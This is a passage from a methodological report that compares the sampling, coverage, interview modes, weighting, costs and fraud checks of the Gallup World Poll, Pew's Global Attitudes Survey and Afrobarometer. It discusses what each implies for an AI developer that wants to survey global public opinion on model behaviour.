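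The excluded areas also change from year to year. According to Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2025), the company left out 34 per cent of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's population in 2017 and 19 per cent in 2025. In Ethiopia, it recorded no exclusions in 2017 but left out Amhara, a large region with its own politics, in 2025. A measured change in Ethiopian opinion between the two years could therefore come partly from Amhara's absence.

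In Lebanon in 2017, Gallup replaced the areas under Hezbollah's control with others in the same governorates. Each governorate still had the right number of interviews, but none came from the areas where opinion was most likely to differ.

A survey's choice of languages can exclude as many people as war does. In the first round, in 2005 and 2006, Gallup interviewed only Arabs in the Gulf states. An older edition of Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* estimates that this left out nearly half of adults in Saudi Arabia and more than half in the United Arab Emirates. By 2025, interviewers in both countries could also use English, Hindi and Urdu. Gallup reduced a very large gap just by paying for translation, though migrants who speak none of these languages still cannot take part.

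### What the 98 per cent figure counts

Gallup words its best-known claim about coverage in several ways. In its methodology document, it describes the countries it surveys as "representing more than 98% of the world's adult population", and on its website it calls them "home to 98%" of the world's adults. On its page for general readers, Gallup claims that the surveys "cover more than 98%" of adults "through representative samples", which sounds as if nearly everyone in the world could be selected.

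The country details rule out that reading. About 40 million people live in the excluded parts of Ethiopia alone. In China, which has nearly a fifth of the world's adults, the 2025 survey used an opt-in sample, so nobody had a known chance of selection. The figure makes sense only if it counts everyone who lives in a country Gallup surveys, including people in the areas Gallup leaves out.

Even on that count, 98 per cent is too high for the 2025 World Risk Poll. It covered 140 countries and territories, but not Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria or Yemen, which together have more than 3 per cent of the world's population. Gallup may have surveyed some of these countries without the Foundation's questions, or the 98 per cent may combine several years. The Cookpad document gives a more cautious figure of more than 95 per cent in a typical year.

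Even so, no other program described so far reaches as many countries as quickly. But a developer that borrowed Gallup's phrasing would mislead its readers. It could easily publish both the share of people who live in the countries it surveyed and the share who could have been selected.

### Afghanistan, Cuba and China

Countries missing from one round are sometimes surveyed in others. Gallup has surveyed Afghanistan in other years, including since the Taliban returned to power in 2021, and it reached 1,000 people in Iran by telephone in 2017. A survey can also cover too little of a country to represent it well. In Cuba in 2006, interviewers worked only in Havana and Santiago, which have about a third of the population.

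Gallup has changed its method in China repeatedly. It interviewed 3,730 people face to face in 2006. In 2017 it combined face-to-face and telephone interviews and left out Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2020 it interviewed only by telephone. For the World Risk Polls of 2023 and 2025, it bought access to commercial online panels whose members had volunteered, and set quotas for age, sex, region and education. The 2025 sample had 3,010 people and left out only Tibet.

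Gallup tries to correct the panel sample with propensity weighting. It compares panel members with people from its earlier surveys of China and estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in a panel. It then gives more weight to panel members who resemble the people that panels usually miss. Like any weighting of volunteers, this assumes that those members think like the people they stand in for. The method also depends on the earlier surveys, which become more dated every year.

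Loschky told Lumivero that the World Poll does not rely on volunteers or online panels. In the 2025 round, this was true of the other 139 countries and territories but not of China, whose size gives the exception a large effect on global results. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that the usual margin of error does not apply to a sample like China's, yet its country table gives China a margin of 2.4 points, one of the smallest listed.

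### The switch to telephone in 2020

COVID-19 made home visits impossible in most countries. Gallup had planned to survey more than 140 countries in 2020, 34 of them by telephone. It surveyed 116 countries and areas, according to Gallup (2021), and did nearly all the interviews by telephone. The World Happiness Report (2021), an annual ranking of countries that relies on the poll, put the 2020 round at about two thirds of its usual size. Gallup still relied largely on the telephone in 2021 and resumed home visits in most of the affected countries in 2022.

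The switch changed who could take part. Gallup estimated that it could reach less than 80 per cent of people by phone in a few countries, such as Ethiopia, Zambia and Venezuela. In countries like these, interviewers asked whoever answered a mobile to list the members of their household, so that people without a phone of their own could also be selected. The samples still often contained too many young and educated people, so Gallup added employment, region or urban residence to the weights.

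The results also changed. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years highly. Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, reported in Diplomatic Courier's *How the Pandemic Shaped Happiness* (2022) that the thriving share rose by an average of five percentage points in developing countries between 2019 and 2020. It barely changed in rich countries, where Gallup had used the telephone all along. In Ethiopia, it reached its highest level in nine years of surveys, as a civil war began. In Egypt, it was 18 per cent by telephone in 2020 and fell to 8 per cent when interviewers returned to people's homes in 2021.

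Clifton considered another explanation, that the surveys happened to take place at good moments. China's thriving share rose from 19 to 31 per cent, and the 2020 interviews there began months after the Wuhan lockdown ended. But Gallup changed the interview mode in China too, so the Chinese results can't separate the two explanations. India is more useful because Gallup used both modes there in 2020. Ratings rose in both, which suggests some of the improvement was real, but people interviewed by telephone gave higher ratings.

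That gap could arise because people answer differently on the phone, or because people with phones have better lives. Other research suggests that people do answer differently on the phone, at least when asked about well-being. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) found that people in a large British survey consistently reported higher well-being by telephone than face to face. But Clifton cites a British government test in which the difference was only 0.04 points. *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui, 2025) compared telephone and web answers in the Global Flourishing Study, which Gallup fields for Harvard and Baylor universities. On average, scores were higher by telephone.

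This does not show how a change of survey mode would affect questions about AI. People may be more embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they are unhappy than to say they want a chatbot to refuse something. But a five-point shift is about as large as the changes in opinion a developer might want to track. A developer that has to change modes should use both for one round, randomly assign respondents to one or the other, and measure the difference.

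### A short questionnaire and its limits

A face-to-face interview lasts about an hour and a telephone interview about 30 minutes. Most core questions have yes-or-no answers. Gallup chose this format because people in different cultures use rating scales differently, with some more willing than others to pick the extremes. Simple questions are also easier to translate and quicker to ask.

In *A Debate on the Strengths, Limitations, Uses and Misuses of the Gallup World Poll*, published by Rausch, Haidt and colleagues, the economist David Blanchflower argues that asking whether someone felt worried or sad yesterday cannot identify people with serious mental health problems. Yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour would have a similar weakness. They could establish how many people want a model to discuss suicide with a distressed user, but not how strongly those people feel or which circumstances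 would change their minds.

Blanchflower also objects to the sample size. Jonathan Rothwell and Rajesh Srinivasan of Gallup reply that 1,000 interviews are enough for a national estimate in a country of any size, and that researchers can combine several years to study smaller groups. They are right about national estimates. But a group that makes up a fifth of the sample has a margin of error of about 7 points in any one year, before any design effect, and combining years helps only if opinion has stayed much the same. That may be a reasonable assumption for life satisfaction, but it is a poor one for opinions about AI.

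Gallup also faces political limits, despite its central control. In 2025, it did not ask people in Bahrain, Kuwait, Morocco, Niger, Oman, Saudi Arabia or Tajikistan how much their government cares about them. In Saudi Arabia, it dropped eight of the Foundation's questions, including those on discrimination by religion, sex and skin colour. There and in Tajikistan, it removed the category for answers about politics and corruption from a question about the greatest risk to people's safety. The World Values Survey lost similar questions in Egypt, so the problem seems to affect both a local academic team and an American company.

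### How Gallup pays for the poll

Gallup sells subscriptions to World Poll data, offers to add customers' questions to the survey, and runs separate commissioned studies, including fieldwork for Pew Research Center. One public price is on AWS Marketplace, where the *Gallup World Poll Data License* costs US$35,000 for 12 months' access to the data from 2005 to 2020. That is less than two cents for each of the more than 2 million respondents, but World Values Survey data are free.

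Adding questions to the Gallup World Poll is cheaper than running a new survey because the sampling, travel and search for respondents are shared. Lloyd's Register Foundation has to fit its questions into 10 minutes, a sixth of a face-to-face interview, and dropped a set on transport partly for lack of space. It asked about risks from AI in earlier rounds.

Clients can also release the data they paid for. Gallup's *Global Datasets for Public Use* includes a 76-country survey of trust, patience and altruism conducted for the Briq Institute, a German research centre. Gallup keeps its clients' identities confidential, so a developer that wanted the public to know who paid for its questions would have to announce it itself, as the Foundation does.

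Gallup does not publish the World Poll's total cost, but the budget of the Global Flourishing Study gives some idea of what Gallup charges. Baylor University's *Baylor and Harvard Researchers Partner in Long-Term, Global Study of Human Flourishing* (2021) announced a budget of US$43.4 million to survey 240,000 people in 22 countries every year for five years. If everyone answered every year, that would be 1.2 million interviews at about US$36 each. But the study follows about 200,000 people, according to Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, which raises the figure to about US$43 per interview.

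Both figures assume that nobody drops out. If 60 per cent of the 200,000 took part in an average year, the cost would be about US$72 per interview. But the budget covers the whole study, so some of it presumably paid for researchers and data management rather than fieldwork. Many participants also answered online, and contacting the same people again is cheaper than finding new ones.

South Africa's grant for the World Values Survey was in the same range, at just under US$70 per face-to-face interview. At US$43 to US$70 each, the 143,459 interviews of the 2025 round would have cost between US$6 million and US$10 million. That is only a guess, but it shows why Gallup divides the cost among many clients.

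## Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Survey

Pew Research Center covers far fewer countries than Gallup. Its parent organisation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, is its main funder, so it does not need national teams to raise money or clients to buy questions. According to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys*, the center's staff choose the subject, the countries and the sample design. They often hire a coordinating contractor, which finds a local firm in each country to do the interviews.

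In 2025, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April, and another 3,605 in the United States. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *International Opinion on Global Threats*, list the countries by mode:

| Mode | Countries in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom |
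| Face to face | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
| Probability panel | Australia, the United States |

Gallup, Langer Research Associates and, in Australia, the Social Research Centre managed the work outside the United States. The same round supplied the data for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*.

In 2026, Pew kept all 25 countries and added Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports 42,151 interviews outside the United States, with the same three contractors. The fieldwork took about three months, compared with nine for Gallup's 2025 round, so a major world event is less likely to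 fall between one country's interviews and another's.

Pew's staff choose the countries, and Pew's account of the process includes no criteria. A core of countries appears every year, and 10 of the 12 additions in 2026 had last taken part in 2024. The World Bank classifies all of the countries as high- or middle-income, so Pew's interviewers reach people without internet access in India and Kenya but nobody in the low-income countries where most people are offline. Only four of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. The countries on the 2026 list and the United States together have a little over half of the world's population.

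Surveying fewer countries keeps the cost down. If Pew paid between US$43 and US$70 per interview, the range estimated above for Gallup, its 2026 interviews outside the United States would have cost between US$1.8 million and US$3 million, less than a third of the estimate for Gallup's 2025 round. Each extra country, with 1,000 interviews, would add US$43,000 to US$70,000. These figures are guesses, but they explain why a single funder can pay for Pew's survey and would struggle to pay for Gallup's.

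### China and other gaps

The largest country missing from both lists is China, where foreign organisations need official approval to run a survey. Pew used to survey there, but its samples covered 57 per cent of the population, mostly in cities, according to an undated Pew interview about its methods. Sending trained interviewers across the whole country would have taken many weeks and cost too much. If the other 43 per cent differed from the people covered by 20 points on a question, the national figure would have been off by 8.6 points.

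Pew now asks people in other countries what they think of China but publishes no results from China itself. Gallup includes China by surveying volunteers from online panels. China's absence is clear from Pew's results, but readers of Gallup's global averages have to look up how it surveyed China. A developer that followed Pew, however, would have no information about nearly a fifth of the world's adults.

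Pew sometimes uses other organisations' surveys instead of its own, as in a study of religion in China that relied on surveys run by Chinese universities. It also does this in countries that are easier to survey. For a report on German and American opinion, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,015 Americans through an online probability panel and took the German results from a telephone survey of 1,503 people by the Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation. The report lists who ran each survey, how and when. A developer could borrow data in the same way, although it could not choose the questions and would have to allow for differences between online and telephone surveys.

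Pew also leaves out parts of countries and territories. It could not survey in Gaza in 2026, according to Silver and Clancy (2026), so its Palestinian results cover only the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Its earlier surveys of Pakistan left out 15 per cent of the population because of violence in the border regions. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows no Pakistani figures from before 2026 on opinion of the United States. According to the questionnaire, Pew drops some past results because the samples differed in design or coverage, and the older samples were often less representative. This shortens the published trend but keeps readers from mistaking a change in coverage for a change in opinion.

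### Telephone, doorstep or panel

Pew surveys people by phone where enough of them have phones and local firms have experience with phone surveys. It uses random-digit dialling and calls each number up to five times in most countries. In Hungary, Poland and South Korea it dials only mobiles, and elsewhere it combines mobiles with landlines. It then chooses whom to interview in much the same way as Gallup.

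Like Gallup's, Pew's face-to-face interviewers make up to three attempts to complete each interview. Where an address register is available, as in Turkey, they visit addresses selected from it instead of following a random route.

In the United States, Pew uses its American Trends Panel, whose members agree to take surveys regularly. According to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, Pew recruits members by post, choosing addresses at random from a postal file that covers 90 to 98 per cent of the population. It invites the adult with the next birthday in each household to join. In March 2026, 3,377 members answered online and 130 by telephone. Australia's panel works similarly, and 99 per cent of its respondents answered online in 2025.

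With these panels, Pew can survey people online without letting them sign themselves up, but the panels do not solve non-response. In the American survey, 87 per cent of the members Pew invited took part. When people who had declined to join or had left the panel are included, the response rate was 3 per cent, about the same as for Gallup's telephone surveys in Western Europe.

Pew has changed modes several times. It moved to the telephone in Italy in 2020 and Greece in 2021, and in Hungary and Poland it used both modes in 2024 before giving up home visits. The topline questionnaire gives both sets of results. The share of people with a favourable view of the United States was:

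| Country and year | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2024 | Telephone, 62% | Face to face, 52% |
| Poland, 2024 | Telephone, 77% | Face to face, 86% |
| Australia, 2020 | Telephone, 32% | Online panel, 30% |
| Australia, 2021 | Telephone, 49% | Online panel, 47% |

The Hungarian and Polish gaps are too large for chance to explain easily, and they run in opposite directions. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the telephone interviews were in February and the home visits in the spring. But a developer could not measure the effect of interview mode in one country and apply the same correction everywhere.

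Fieldwork can also change how many people give an opinion. In India, the share of respondents who gave no opinion of the United States rose from 9 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2024. Pew moved the 2023 results to a separate table because of differences like this one. The favourable share fell from 65 to 51 per cent and the unfavourable share from 26 to 15 per cent, so the United States became slightly more popular among people with an opinion. Many people have never thought about how a chatbot should behave, so a developer should publish the share who don't know and tell interviewers how hard to press for an answer.

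### India's design, and what Pew discloses

Pew publishes its survey methods for every country and year. For India, Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) describes a sample of 350 villages and urban wards, stratified by region and by urban or rural location. Of these, 250 formed the national sample. The other 100 came from subdistricts where most people are Muslim, to provide enough Muslims for separate analysis. Interviewers completed 3,545 interviews in 12 languages, about 10 in each village or ward. Pew gave the extra interviews less weight so that Muslim areas were not overrepresented in the national figures.

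The design effect was 3.20, so the sample was about as precise as 1,108 independent interviews, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If ρ, the correlation between answers within a cluster, were 0.05, clustering alone would give a design effect of only 1.45, so the rest must come from the weights or a higher ρ. Pew gave up some national precision to learn more about a minority, and a developer that cared about minority views might reasonably do the same.

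The survey left out the states of Manipur, Meghalaya, Mizoram, Nagaland and Sikkim, two groups of islands, and anywhere that bad weather or insecurity made inaccessible. These states and islands have less than 1 per cent of India's population, so omitting them hardly affects the national average, but they are home to about a fifth of India's Christians, according to the 2011 census.

Other countries' entries show how much precision varies between surveys:

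| Country | Mode | Interviews | Design effect | Effective sample size | Places left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Face to face | 1,049 | 2.44 | 430 | Areas with few people or unknown population density |
| Nigeria | Face to face | 1,037 | 1.90 | 546 | Adamawa, Borno, Yobe and disputed parts of Taraba |
| Italy | Telephone | 1,007 | 2.18 | 462 | None listed |
| Australia | Probability panel | 1,829 | 1.21 | 1,512 | None listed |

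Italy's telephone sample has no clusters, but weighting alone reduces its precision by more than half. Pew's margins of error account for both clustering and weighting, unlike Gallup's, so Kenya's margin of 4.7 points is realistic.

Pew's 2025 entries name the excluded places but not their share of the population, and they give no response rates. Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup's client, discloses both figures. Readers of Pew's entries have to work out that the three Nigerian states left out entirely have about 7 per cent of the country's people. The entries do show that Pew did not weight the Nigerian sample by education, although it did so in every other country that year.

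### The argument over opt-in panels

Pew Research Center does not use opt-in online panels to measure opinion abroad, because it doubts that such samples are representative and sees no established way to gauge their accuracy across countries. In the United States, researchers can compare a panel with government statistics and good probability surveys, but in many countries they have much less to compare it with.

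Pew's own evidence is American and mostly concerns bogus respondents, people who answer without reading the questions so they can collect the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 volunteers. It included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6 per cent claimed to use a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 18 per cent failed at least one trap question.

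Bogus respondents tend to say yes. In Mercer's sample, 7 per cent of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, the figure was 1 to 2 per cent in probability panels. Such answers most distort estimates of rare opinions. Suppose 5 per cent of genuine respondents want a model to fulfil some request, and the bogus respondents, 7 per cent of the sample, say yes to everything. Measured support would be nearly 12 per cent, more than double the true figure. If genuine support were 50 per cent, measured support would be 53.5 per cent.

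Mercer tested three ways to remove bogus respondents. Excluding everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7 to 1 per cent. A commercial screening service cut it to 2 per cent but rejected nearly half the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised it to 12 per cent, because many honest people declined to give their details and many bogus respondents gave ones that matched. An AI developer that verified identities this way could therefore make its data worse.

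In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, an interview from May 2026, its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, concedes some points to supporters of opt-in panels. She accepts that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results for the opinion of all adults on a simple question. She adds that some recent probability polls were badly wrong because of poor weighting, and that recruiting by post is slow and expensive. Pew's American panel also consists of unusually willing people, because its response rate is only 3 per cent. In *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, SSRS, the survey company that runs that panel for Pew, offers the compromise of using a probability sample alongside the opt-in one, which helps to identify bad data.

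Online panels also let respondents read two long answers from a model side by side and choose between them, which would be hard over the telephone.

These are good arguments for using volunteers in rich countries to test questions or measure majority opinion, but they are weaker for young people and minorities. In a 2023 comparison by Pew Research Center, errors for young and for Hispanic adults were nearly twice as large as for the whole population, partly because bogus respondents often claim to belong to those groups. Even screening out every bogus respondent would not add people who are offline, which is the main objection to an opt-in panel in Kenya or India.

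### Answers written by AI

Language models can now complete whole questionnaires and pass nearly all the usual attention checks. It is less clear how often people use them to do so. Mercer classified 1 per cent of written answers as probably AI-generated, but those had an obvious style, and less obvious ones may have escaped notice. A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, paid for the study and built the detection tool. The rate evidently depends heavily on the supplier, but these figures are only a lower limit because they exclude AI-generated answers that went undetected.

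Kennedy favors probability panels because they give members little financial incentive to cheat. In her example, someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at US$1 per survey, would make US$30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about US$11 for each, so cheating would earn them at most US$22 a month. This makes large-scale fraud pointless. A member could still paste a question into a chatbot to save effort, but that would be difficult in a face-to-face interview.

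Some companies now ask a model to predict people's answers instead of surveying them. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that these synthetic surveys estimate American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Kennedy says synthetic surveys also understate disagreement. Using them for AI value input would be circular, because a model's guesses about public opinion would help determine how models behave.

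### The dispute over near-duplicate interviews

An interviewer, or the firm that employs them, can also fabricate data by copying a genuine interview and changing a few answers so that the copy is not exact. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) proposed a test for this in *Don't Get Duped*. For each respondent, a program finds the other respondent in the survey whose answers are most similar. If the two match on more than 85 per cent of questions, the respondent counts as a high match. If more than 5 per cent of respondents are high matches, the test flags the survey as likely to contain falsified data.

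They set the threshold by simulation. In 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, no two respondents gave the same answers to more than 85 per cent of the questions. They then tested 1,008 real surveys, including some by Pew and Afrobarometer, and flagged nearly one in five. A *Science* report quoted in Behind the Black's *Fraud in many science surveys* put the share flagged at 5 per cent in wealthy Western countries and 26 per cent in developing ones.

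Pew asked them to withdraw the paper, and they refused, according to Simanaitis Says (2016). Pew's technical reply came from Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*. Their main objection was that the simulated population was split evenly on every question, which real populations are not. If a share *p* of people say yes, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability

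*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split, but 0.82 when 90 per cent agree. In a sample of 1,000, each respondent also has 999 others to match, so pairs with nearly identical answers are much more common than one might expect.

Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulation with a different level of agreement on each question. In the median survey, 15 per cent of respondents were high matches when there were 60 questions, and 91 per cent were when there were 20. They also applied the test to American telephone surveys in which supervisors had monitored the calls. Between 12 and 39 per cent of respondents in four political surveys were high matches, and 39 per cent of Mormons in a large survey about religion were too.

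Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85 per cent was "not a magic number" and that a flag was a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud. He suspected interviewers and local firms, not the organisations that hire them. The test had already helped his own project, the Arab Barometer, find a small set of fabricated interviews, and had helped another project discover that it had published the wrong data file.

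Pew had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound, so one in five is not a reliable estimate of how many surveys contain fabricated data. The flagged surveys may still contain fabricated data. The test cannot show whether the higher rate of flagged surveys in developing countries comes from more fabrication or from populations that agree more and questionnaires with fewer answer options.

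Checking for near-duplicate responses would be especially misleading for a developer that asked 20 yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour, because most honest respondents would give nearly the same answers as someone else. Simmons and colleagues recommend combining several checks, such as the time spent on each section, recordings from random points in the interview, and return visits to confirm that the interview took place. A developer would need to write these into the contract before fieldwork began, because interviews cannot be recorded afterwards.

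## Afrobarometer

Afrobarometer combines Gallup's central control with the World Values Survey's reliance on local organisations. Its staff write the questionnaire, set the sampling rules and raise most of the money. A national partner in each country, such as a university laboratory in Chad or a consultancy in Comoros, draws the sample, hires the interviewers and presents the results.

Afrobarometer started in 12 countries in 1999 and has completed ten rounds of surveys. It now has a secretariat in Accra and four regional core partners, which supervise 40 national partners. Three of the core partners are research institutes in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The fourth is Innovante Recherche en Economie et Gouvernance in Benin, which the network appointed for French-speaking Africa in late 2025, on probation for one survey round.

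Afrobarometer chooses its national partners through competitive bidding. According to its *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022), the core partner advertises the position, aims for at least three bids and scores them against a standard framework. The winner runs three rounds of surveys, which takes about six years, and then has to bid again. The network can reopen the bidding earlier if a partner performs badly. In the last quarter of 2025, it put the role out to bid again in eight countries, including Nigeria, Tanzania and Senegal, according to Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

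Each survey has a fixed-price contract, which pays the partner in four instalments:

- About 10 per cent on signing, for sampling and translation.
- About 50 per cent once the core partner has approved the sample and the partner has supplied translated questionnaires, the names of its field staff and a route plan for each team.
- About 20 per cent once the partner has uploaded every interview and reported every substitution.
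- About 20 per cent once it has presented the results in public.

Afrobarometer can withhold half the price of a survey before interviews begin. The World Values Survey Association has no payment to withhold when a sample falls short, because its survey teams raise their own money.

### One sample, from the census to the doorstep

The Round 9 manual describes the sampling in enough detail to follow one survey of 1,200 people from start to finish. A later manual may have changed some details, but the network's current sampling summary describes the same stages.

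Afrobarometer surveys citizens aged 18 or over. This excludes foreign residents, who make up roughly a fifth of the population in Côte d'Ivoire. People in dormitories, prisons, barracks and hospitals are also excluded. Domestic workers don't count as members of their employer's household, so live-in workers can't be selected unless they have separate quarters.

The national partner starts with the latest census. If it is more than about five years old, the partner obtains official projections or asks a demographer for growth rates, which should differ by region and between urban and rural areas. Projections reduce the problem that an old census caused for Gallup in the Gambia, provided the assumed growth rates are about right.

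Next, the partner divides the country into strata, usually the urban and rural parts of each province. A sample of 1,200 has 150 enumeration areas with 8 interviews in each, and the partner shares these areas among the strata in proportion to population. If the towns of one province have 10 per cent of the country's adults, they get 15 areas.

In towns, the partner then selects areas with probability proportional to size. In the countryside, this would scatter the areas so widely that teams would spend whole days travelling, so most countries add a stage. In the manual's example, a country with 300 districts and a population that is 80 per cent rural needs 120 rural areas. If the partner selected these directly, they could fall in as many as 120 districts. Instead, it selects 60 districts in proportion to their rural population and then two areas in each, which keeps the number of rural interviews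 at 960.

Pairing areas costs some precision, because people in the same district are likely to be somewhat alike even if they live in different villages. Suppose the correlation between answers is 0.05 within an area and 0.02 between two areas in the same district. Each respondent then has 7 neighbours of the first kind and 8 of the second, so the design effect is

1 + 7 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.02 = 1.51,

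compared with 1.35 without pairing. The 960 rural interviews would be worth about 636 independent ones instead of 711. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much the shorter routes save. Afrobarometer advises against pairing in small countries such as Lesotho and Benin, where it would save little.

If a list and map of all households in an area exist, the supervisor picks eight households at random, and the team doesn't need a walking route. Otherwise, the supervisor lays a grid over a map of the area and uses random numbers to choose a starting point. If there is no map, a local councillor or official helps to sketch one. Choosing a random point on a map favours thinly settled places because it gives every hectare, rather than every household, the same chance of selection.

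Four interviewers set off from a landmark near that point. One walks towards the sun, one away from it, and the other two at right angles. Each does one interview at the fifth household and another at the tenth household after that, which gives eight for the area. In a settlement of 20 households or fewer, the supervisor drops off only one interviewer and takes the others to the next settlement, so that all eight interviews don't come from one small place.

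Interviewers alternate between men and women. After interviewing a man, the interviewer lists the women aged 18 or over in the next household, and a tablet picks one at random. This guarantees a nearly equal number of men and women, which the World Values Survey's Indonesian team did not achieve. It also makes a person's chance of selection depend on who they live with. In a home with one man and three women, the man has a 1 in 2 chance and each woman has a 1 in 6 chance.

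Before the team leaves, the supervisor returns to one of the eight households to check that the interviewer spoke to the right person. These checks cover 12.5 per cent of interviews, slightly more than the minimum in Serbia's World Values Survey but less than half the share in South Korea's.

### The stated margin and the weights

Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* gives a margin of error of "no more than" 2.8 percentage points for 1,200 interviews. This figure assumes a simple random sample. Clustering would raise it to between 3.3 and 4.4 points for correlations within areas of 0.05 to 0.2. The margin of 2.0 points for 2,400 interviews also ignores clustering, although Afrobarometer's manual explains that clustering reduces precision. In South Africa, the network has held only four interviews in each area, which lowers the design effect at a correlation of 0.05 from 1.35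 to 1.15.

The weights may introduce a further error. In a protocol that Afrobarometer wrote for Round 5, the weight for an urban respondent is

(*N*/*P*) ÷ (8/*M*ᵢ × *S*/*M*).

Here *N* is the number of interviews, *P* the country's population, *M*ᵢ the population of the respondent's area, *S* the combined population of the selected areas in the stratum, and *M* the population of the stratum. Only *M*ᵢ varies within a stratum, so respondents in larger areas get larger weights. These weights are correct if every area had the same chance of selection. But if larger areas had a larger chance, each adult's overall chance was the same and the weights should be equal.

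The protocol's example from Uganda includes two rural areas in the same district, with populations of 1,106 and 1,558. If the partner selected them in proportion to size, the formula would wrongly give people in the second area 1.4 times the weight of people in the first. The error is small where areas have similar populations, which census offices usually aim for. Afrobarometer was revising its weighting protocols in 2025.

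Afrobarometer's weights for combined data treat every country as if it were the same size, so Cape Verde, with about half a million people, counts as much as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. This makes sense for describing a typical African country. A developer who wants an average for the continent's whole population would have to rescale the weights by population, as Gallup does for its global figures.

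### Empty homes and missing languages

If the selected person is out, the interviewer makes an appointment and returns once, later that day. If this fails, the interviewer moves to the very next household and starts again. After a refusal, the interviewer goes to the tenth household along the route. The interviewer may never replace the selected person with a spouse or anyone else in the same home.

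This prevents the worst kind of substitution, but the time limit is strict. Interviewers list only people who will be home that day, so someone working away for a week cannot be selected. Afrobarometer allows two attempts, compared with up to three for Gallup and Pew. According to IHSN, 94.9 per cent of Round 6 interviews took place on the first visit to the household. The figure covers only completed interviews, so it doesn't show how many households the interviewers gave up on, but it means Afrobarometer's data come overwhelmingly from people who were easy to find.

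People who are home for interviews probably differ from those who are not. Most interviews take place between 8 am and 6 pm, and Afrobarometer warns its partners that men in cities are often at work then and recommends including a weekend day. Alternating between men and women keeps the sample balanced by gender, but men at home on a weekday morning may be older or out of work, and may use AI less than men at the office.

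The World Bank's *Afrobarometer Survey 2019-2021* (2025) has data on why households dropped out in Round 8. For 655 of the 48,084 interviews, the fifth household the interviewer tried also failed. The reasons were:

| Reason the fifth household failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Home empty, or selected person never there | 300 |
| Refusal | 160 |
| Nobody of the required sex | 96 |
| No adults in the household | 68 |
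| Not a citizen, or spoke only a foreign language | 17 |
| Deaf, or spoke no survey language | 10 |
| Other | 4 |

Absence seems to exclude far more people than language does, though these were unusually difficult cases and the proportions may differ at the first household.

Language could still exclude a good part of a small community. Respondents choose from the languages the partner has translated the questionnaire into, and if they speak none of them, the interviewer has to go elsewhere. *800 languages and counting*, a working paper on Afrobarometer's data, draws on interviews with 53,973 people in 35 countries who speak more than 800 languages at home. By early 2024, the network had interviewed people in just over 100 languages, according to Dulani (2024) in *Voices of ordinary Africans, indicators for the world*. Many respondents must therefore answer in a second language. People who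 speak only a small local language are likely to be older, rural and less educated, and a survey without a translation for them would not record their views.

Afrobarometer asks partners to draw the sample early, partly so they can see which minority languages they will need in the selected areas. This method is more precise than the World Values Survey's 15 per cent threshold. Interviewers also test each translation on at least four people.

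Afrobarometer's rule for translating "democracy" would also suit questions about AI. Interviewers always read the word in the national language, such as English, French or Swahili, even when the rest of the interview is in a local one, and translate it only if the respondent does not understand. Many local languages probably have no settled term for "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence" either, and if translators each invented one, respondents in the same country would be answering different questions.

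### Rules for dangerous areas

Afrobarometer has no general rule on when an area is too dangerous to survey. National partners consult their core partner, and together they decide whether to delay the survey, exclude the area or replace it. Partners have to report how many people they excluded, in which regions and why.

A partner may replace an individual area with another drawn at random from the same stratum, so a rural area is replaced by another rural area in the same province. Acceptable reasons include insecurity, disease, a washed-out bridge and obstruction by local officials. If an area has no public transport, the partner is supposed to hire a vehicle rather than replace the area. Gallup is less strict about remote places, as its exclusions in Senegal show.

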